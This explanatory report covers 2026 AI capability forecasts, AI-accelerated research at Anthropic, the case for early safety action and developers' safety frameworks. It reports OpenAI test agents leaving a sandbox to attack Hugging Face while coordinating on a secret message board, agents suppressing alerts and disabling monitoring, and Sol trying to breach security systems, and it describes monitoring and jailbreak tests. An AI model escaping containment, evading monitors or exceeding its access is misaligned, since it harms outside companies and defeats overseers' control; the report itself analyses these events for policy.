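METR's November figures are a 27-hour horizon at 50% success and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work-month (167 hours) in about 9.5 months, or September 2027, and a work-year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months, or autumn 2028. The table shows how these times change under other assumptions.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
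|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR, 50% success) | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 27 hours | 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 18 months | 43 months |
| 5.3 hours (estimate for 80% success) | 3.6 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 2.2 hours (estimate from OpenAI's own tasks, 50% success) | 3.6 months | 22 months | 35 months |

Even if METR's horizon is twelve times too long for real research work, as OpenAI's results suggest, the dates are only 13 months later. The last row is optimistic, however, because it assumes that performance on OpenAI's tasks improves as fast as performance on METR's.

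Most definitions of AGI cover far more than METR's software tasks, so none of these dates is a date for AGI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows why progress in one area may not carry over to another. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, apparently because of the reasoning models introduced in 2024. It had not accelerated on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch had little early data for that test, but the result suggests that faster progress depends partly on what developers train models to do.

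Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a worker, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that change alone brings the expected date forward by nearly six months.

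The growth rate could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because spending on it could no longer grow much faster than the budgets themselves. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. Growth could instead speed up if AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI.

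### When AI helps to build AI

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces today's debate to this idea. In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says AI has not reached this point.

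Using AI in research does not by itself cause an explosion. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, gives the condition for AI-run research to sustain itself: without human input, each generation must improve the next by more than the previous generation did. Economists describe each step of the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that making AI 1% more capable raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes the next AI 0.8% more capable. The first improvement of 1% then leads to a second of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%, a third of 0.16%, and so on. If r is the product of the elasticities, the total improvement is:

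1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), when r is less than 1

With r at 0.4, an initial gain of 1% grows and levels off at about 1.7%. If r is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the last and the process sustains itself.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cheryl Wu and eight other economists, two of them at METR, models several such loops together. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are too weak to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplified formula above, r would then be between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's contribution would raise a 1% gain to at most 1.25%.

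Some parts of AI research are much easier to automate than others. Cunningham notes that agents can cheaply try many prompts or changes to a harness. Pretraining is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a more ordinary obstacle: someone may have to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. If the remaining human steps take a fixed amount of time, they limit the overall speed-up even if everything else becomes almost instant.

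### Inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of this feedback so far. Anthropic invited METR to check its claim that progress had not yet reached a threshold in the company's safety policy. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and surveys of staff, and held about 15 interviews.

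According to excerpts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It also estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark figure is about 0.7, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast.

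The acceleration came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, not from Anthropic's models doing the research by themselves. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet autonomously make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the study.

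In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may have misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI. Even if they were right, overall progress could have increased much less. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast.

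Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free model usage, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

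The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted a podcast episode on the study, he argues that Claude Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which would normally produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up from about 1.9 to 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on those scores, which were the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but readers cannot judge the stronger evidence for themselves.

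Even a lasting doubling in the speed of progress would not reconcile the forecasts at the start of this section. If the expert panel's median of 2050 assumed no acceleration, halving the 24 years from 2026 would move it to 2038. For the AI Futures Project's dates to be right, either progress must keep accelerating or the panel must have greatly overestimated how much work remains.

### How much comes from spending?

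Growing inputs could explain much of the faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also use compute to run models after training, including the agents that write software, design experiments and produce training data. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that this use has grown enormously since METR's baseline period. He also notes an objection from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind that spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

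This is consistent with METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, since much of the extra computing power runs the AI that helps with research, but it affects how long the acceleration can last. If progress doubled because Anthropic bought far more AI labour, it might stop accelerating when the budget stops growing. If each new model also makes every dollar of research more productive, acceleration could continue on a fixed budget. To decide between these explanations, we would need figures for total computing power, including experiments and internal use, and for the gains it produced.

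Ball calls the present process weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in METR's study but almost none of strong recursion, because people probably still specify most of the tasks. He adds that weak recursion could still produce very rapid progress.

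The economist Robin Hanson doubts that faster progress in mathematics and coding would soon transform other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a large collection of separate skills. If it is mostly separate skills, a superhuman programmer would still need extensive development before it could manage a hospital or settle a labour dispute. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its study cannot be used to settle this question.

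## What are the arguments for and against acting before artificial general intelligence exists?

The case for acting before AGI exists is strong for inexpensive practices that are easy to revise, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. It is much weaker for expensive rules that may not work and are hard to repeal. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than 20 years, so governments and companies have to decide when to start without knowing how long they have.

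### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that nobody can foresee a technology's effects on society while it is still new (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people discover the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have restricted cars in 1910, but few people then foresaw the smog and congestion. By 1960 the problems were obvious, but whole suburbs depended on the roads.

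This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only once people use it widely and build other things around it.

Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to Collingridge's dilemma. Supporters of early rules argue that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established, while opponents argue that too little is known early on to regulate it well. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questions them all. The assumption about time, that a technology is first young and then established, fits AI poorly, because many businesses already depend on AI, yet each new model can bring abilities that nobody has seen in use.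 Collingridge still thought control was possible, and advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge expected knowledge to improve as a technology matured, but AI developers may replace a model before researchers finish studying it carefully.

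### Preparation takes time, and no alarm will sound

It takes time to write a safety practice, persuade companies to adopt it and find out whether it works. If that takes 18 months and METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow 32-fold in the meantime, from 27 hours to about five months of work. A company that starts only when it sees a dangerous ability would then be applying its safeguard to a very different system.

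*Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal, assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. It argues that governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee such systems, so they can't wait until the systems exist. This is a good argument for hiring experts and setting up testing laboratories, which would be useful under many different rules. It is a weaker argument for writing the detailed rules now, because the proposal also assumes deep uncertainty about what the systems will be able to do.

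One argument against early action is that a safeguard designed for today's models may be obsolete in 18 months. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) replies that AI companies should handle safety practices as they handle products, by releasing an early version and improving it. A company that has already run a flawed test several times knows what to fix, so it has less to learn at once than a company that waits for the perfect test.

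Waiting for AGI also requires a way to tell that it has arrived, and none exists. Current systems already meet some definitions and fail others, and OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped the expert panel that was to verify a claim of AGI. In "AGI is not a milestone," a post for their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects. They generally oppose drastic measures, but if they are right about this, a plan to begin when AGI arrives has no starting date. A company could reasonably wait for a specific event, such as a model passing a particular test, but it would have to choose the event in advance.

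### A rule for deciding

The choice between starting now and waiting depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that waiting leaves too little time to put the practice in place.
- L is the average loss that would follow in that case.
- r is the share of the loss that the practice would prevent.
- c is the extra cost of starting early.

If waiting would have left enough time, an early start prevents no additional loss. If it would not, which has a probability of p, an early start saves r × L. The expected saving is therefore p × r × L, and starting now pays if:

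p × r × L > c

If a practice has a 10% chance of being needed (p = 0.1) and would then prevent a tenth of the loss (r = 0.1), adopting it early is worthwhile if it costs less than 1% of the loss, or $1 billion for a loss of $100 billion. A practice can therefore be worth starting even if it will probably prove unnecessary and would prevent only a small part of the damage.

The cost c includes any benefits that the practice delays and the expense of redoing it when the technology changes, but not costs that the company would have to pay later anyway. The probability p differs from the chance that AGI arrives soon, because some harms can come from systems much less capable than AGI and some safeguards take only weeks to introduce.

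Uncertainty about r can reverse the result. If a practice is equally likely to prevent 20% of the loss or none of it, r averages 0.1 and the result is unchanged. But a practice can also make matters worse, for example if a reassuring test leads a company to give a dangerous model more freedom. If the practice is as likely to add 20% to the loss as to prevent 20% of it, r averages zero and even a very cheap early start is a waste.

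For rules that are hard to undo, the calculation needs an extra term, because a mistake keeps costing money after everyone has noticed it. If the chance of a bad rule is b and the lasting damage is D, early action is worthwhile only if p × r × L is greater than c + b × D. The table applies this to a practice with p = 0.1 and c = 0.5% of L.

| Situation | Expected saving | Expected cost | Better choice |
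|---|---|---|---|
| r is 0.1 and the rule is easy to undo | 1% of L | 0.5% of L | Start now |
| r is only 0.04 | 0.4% of L | 0.5% of L | Wait |
| r is 0.1, with a 20% chance of a bad rule that does damage worth 4% of L | 1% of L | 1.3% of L | Wait |
| The same, but the rule expires early, which limits the damage to 1% of L | 1% of L | 0.7% of L | Start now |

Adding an expiry date to a rule changes whether acting early is justified, even though it doesn't make the rule better at preventing harm. A small trial can also help, because it lets people measure r instead of guessing it before they adopt the rule in full.

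Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable records or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The consequences of a policy are just as uncertain, because a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely.

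Their criticism is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but the rule is still useful when p is very uncertain. Suppose r is 0.1 and estimates of p range from 0.1% to 50%. A practice that costs less than 0.01% of L then passes whichever estimate is used, and one that costs more than 5% of L fails. The decision depends on the estimate of p only when the cost is between those limits. Uncertainty about r is a harder problem, because a low cost isn't enough to justify a practice that might do more harm than good.

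Narayanan and Kapoor also object that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to laws and licences, but only weakly to a voluntary code.

### The case against early rules

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also use for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning the methods into products, and people adopting those products. Even if the invention is sudden, product development and adoption take time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades,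 which would leave time to write rules based on experience.

Rules written before people have experience with a technology may not suit it. For example, a law might class all uses of AI in insurance as "high-risk", although software that reads scanned forms is far less dangerous than software that refuses claims. A law might also make the developer of a general model responsible for every use of it, even though the developer can't foresee them all. Even developers misjudge their products. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which Microsoft had apparently not expected people to have. Regular revision reduces this problem, but legislatures revise laws slowly.

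Early rules can also favour established companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $20 million spends 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about licensing and about bans on models with downloadable weights, which limit who can build or study advanced AI. With fewer models in use, one flaw can affect many more products, as when worms spread through the many computers running Windows in the 2000s. A government can exempt small companies, but a small company may still have a dangerous model.

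The third objection is that caution delays benefits. If a rule holds back a good medical tool by a year, the patients it would have helped during that year go without it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and adoption a false one. A 2000 US law validating electronic signatures helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Accidents can cause delays too. After one of its agents hacked another company, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

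Finally, preparing for AGI may distract from the harm that AI already does. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the risks that matter more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. These risks come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, so preventing a model from acting against instructions does not address them. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Some measures help with both present and future harms; a duty to report accidents would reveal a biased hiring system as well as a dangerous agent, if "accident" is defined broadly enough. But lawmakers have limited time, and work on hypothetical systems leaves them less of it for existing ones.

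### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They take the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution are used before the technology causes harm, and liability makes those responsible pay afterwards. Resilience combines action before and after harm, since people prepare in advance for harms they may not be able to predict.

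Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose is early action, though they don't call it that. They want governments to fund research on risks, require transparency from developers, protect whistleblowers and build early-warning systems now, because these steps help whatever AI turns out to be. They disagree with people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence mainly about what to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor would encourage competition and openly available models so that defenders everywhere have good tools. People who fear losing control of AI would want fewer copies of the most powerful models, and no compromise fully satisfies both groups.

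Their optimism about the pace of change depends on treating AI like earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI is not normal just because its effects are gradual at first, since they may not stay gradual. But the reply accepts that their policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is unusually powerful, slowing the development of defences while attackers improve is especially dangerous.

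Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question of drastic measures in a May 2026 essay. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that getting AI policy right also matters for democracy and for how governments handle later technologies.

### A break-in before AGI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI had asked the agents to carry out hacking tasks in a supposedly isolated environment, but nobody had told them to leave it or attack another company. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board as they tried to do well in the test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted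 roughly two and a half days.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

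OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint may be fair, but if every major laboratory has identified the problem, the case for a practice they all share is stronger.

The incident supports the claim that serious harm can come before AGI. The agents were good at hacking and working together, and they did not need human-level ability in everything else to attack a real company. The incident is weaker evidence of how large such harm could become, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

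The Hugging Face incident also counts against one premise of *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that a system must prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. OpenAI had not deployed these agents outside the company, and nobody had trusted them with access to Hugging Face. Slow adoption by customers offers little protection against harm that happens during development.

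On the other hand, Hugging Face's response is a good example of the resilience they recommend. The company had no warning and no control over the agents, but it stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

OpenAI has made its own case for resilience. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's leaders comparing AI safeguards to better roads and seat-belt laws, which made cars safe enough for widespread use without stopping people from driving. California replies that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. Under the decision rule, with p and r at 0.1, society gains from any precaution that costs less than 1% of L. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the loss, it gains financially only when the precaution costs less than 0.05%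 of L. When the cost is between those figures, a developer that considers only its own losses will wait too long.

Liability can narrow this gap by making the developer pay for harm to others. California is suing OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which suggests that states do not always need special AI rules to act. It is asking the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and giving up profits might cost far more. Whatever the amount, the state did not sue until four months after the attack.

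Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Stopping tests after the first escape could therefore have prevented the attack with little loss. But OpenAI had already assured the public that it monitored its tests, so having a policy was evidently not enough. Researchers also told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incident raises p in the rule, because dangerous behaviour came before OpenAI was ready for it, but it also gives reason to doubt r.

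The incident is also relevant to Collingridge's claim that harm is unpredictable at first. According to California, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It knew about the general danger, though not that hundreds of its own agents would organise an attack during a test. People can write useful precautions for risks like this one, such as closely watching any agent that can hack, without knowing exactly how the harm will happen.

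Someone who prefers to wait could argue that the attack was a useful warning, and that society can learn from such accidents as it did with earlier technologies. But this works only if people notice the accidents and can recover from them. One of the outside investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot but adds that it might be the last. More capable agents could be harder to catch. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

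### Promising now, paying later

An if-then commitment is meant to avoid a choice between acting early and acting late. In the general form described by Karnofsky (2024), a company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it requires, and promises to delay any model that has the ability until the safeguards are ready. For example, a company could promise that if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such help. The company makes the promise now but bears most of the burden only if the ability appears.

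The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare without slowing development unnecessarily. According to the paper, even the most powerful models at the time were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, such as helping to spread biological weapons. About two years later, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that had dismissed this risk in 2024 because no model yet posed it would have had little time to prepare.

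Promising to apply a safeguard only if a dangerous ability appears can cost much less than applying it immediately. With p and r still at 0.1, the expected benefit of the safeguard is 1% of L, so applying it immediately at a cost of 2% of L is not worthwhile. If writing the commitment and preparing the test costs 0.1% of L, and the dangerous ability has a 30% chance of appearing, the expected cost of the conditional promise is 0.1% plus 30% of 2%, or 0.7% of L. This is less than the expected benefit, so the promise is worth making.

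This calculation assumes that the test always detects the ability. If it detects the ability only one time in five, the expected benefit falls to 0.2% of L and the expected cost to 0.22%, so the promise is no longer worth making. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues highlight if-then commitments as a practical approach, but according to a statement about the report, carried by AAP, the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature" and short of quantitative benchmarks.

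*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, imagines a commitment people would have made in 2020 to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, so the post concludes that companies should pause. One reply is that these triggers are very broad, and that a brief deception in an experiment is much less dangerous than sustained deception in real use. But a company under commercial pressure could use the same reply to explain away almost any trigger. Publishing a precise test in advance makes this harder.

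Passing a capability threshold can sometimes delay a model's development. OpenAI paused work on Astra after the model passed a "critical threshold" in hacking ability, according to a headline in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Astra was not one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

The break-in also shows that a commitment covering only public release would start too late. OpenAI's agents caused harm during the kind of test a company might use to decide whether a model had crossed its threshold. To prevent that, a company has to put some safeguards in place before it knows what the model can do, and pay for them even if the model turns out to be below the threshold. A list of dangerous abilities includes only those the company thought of. A company might have listed hacking and still not have prepared for hundreds of agents planning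 an attack together.

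## What do AI developers' preparatory safety practices require?

A safety framework commits a developer to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, to test for them, and to hold a model back until its safeguards match the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must write one. Under all of these documents, the developer itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough, which is the hardest judgement to make.

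OpenAI first used the top level of its framework in summer 2026, when it found that GPT-6 Astra was exceptionally good at hacking. Astra's release process shows what each step involves.

### From choosing a risk to releasing a model

Developers first choose which risks to track. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and see a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. It treats nuclear weapons only as a research topic, partly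 because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each area. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking software through a security flaw that its makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

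The definition doesn't quantify "many" or "hardened", so someone has to judge whether test results meet it. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as trials by outside experts.

Testing needs a margin for error, because attackers may get more out of a model than testers do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, gives it the best available tools and treats the result as a lower bound. The margin also has to cover growth between tests. If an ability doubles every d months and a developer tests every T months, the ability can grow by this factor before anyone checks again:

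growth between tests = 2^(T/d)

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth by a factor of about 1.8 between tests three months apart and 3.2 between tests six months apart. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, partly to avoid rushed testing, according to its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier policy had also required a sixfold margin for further scaling, but the company found that it could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do after that much scaling.

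OpenAI left a safety margin with Astra by acting before it was sure the model was Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it tightened security at once. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. The model may have seen the answers in training, and the test can't measure ability beyond 100%, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

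Safeguards have to address both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. Against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Even at that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once, if attempts succeeded independently. OpenAI therefore also uses software to screen conversations, applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work. Each added layer helps to the extent that it catches requests the others miss.

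The company monitors the model's work to catch unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, but a faster attack could be over by then.

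The framework has a stricter rule for Critical models, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text gives detailed examples only for the High level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. In August, OpenAI paused only part of its development. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, held back its largest planned run until 28 August and suspended any work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules, but it continued smaller-scale training. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework.

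OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms, so the board is the main check inside the company. Before release, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that also has no numerical threshold. OpenAI decided that Astra met this standard and released it on 3 September, 27 days after first suspecting that the model was Critical.

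When OpenAI releases a model, the framework requires it to publish what it tested, the results and the reasons for its decision, though it may leave out sensitive details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra includes unwelcome findings, notably that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

The last step is to learn from incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. It now does so for every model at least as capable as Sol. It also used the attack to design a new test of whether a model will try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of trials, and Astra tried in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of trials, because even no attempts in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

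Later changes moved the checks earlier in a model's life. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The eventual aim is a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that it can't yet match their rigour. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

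### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic updated its policy to version 3.4 in July 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that count | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment |
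| Who decides | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | The company, with outside review of its risk reports | Company governance bodies |
| At the threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Planned protections and a published argument about the remaining risk | A review of the safety case before release, and before some large internal uses |

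Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company blocks some cybersecurity requests to Fable. A framework covers only the risks that a developer considers most severe. An ability the framework leaves out may still have safeguards, but the developer has made no promise about what it will do when that ability grows.

The companies also set very different thresholds for the same danger, automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI research counts as automated if models could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, better methods and more computing power together have the effect of scaling up a model ninefold in a baseline year, so doubling the rate would mean about an 81-fold gain (9²). OpenAI's Critical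 threshold requires a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative scale, a full year at that speed would bring about a 59,000-fold gain (9⁵). METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks is therefore close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's.

OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is much closer. A model reaches it in self-improvement if, compared with how researchers worked in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In a survey on almost exactly this comparison, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer. At that level, OpenAI requires only tighter security.

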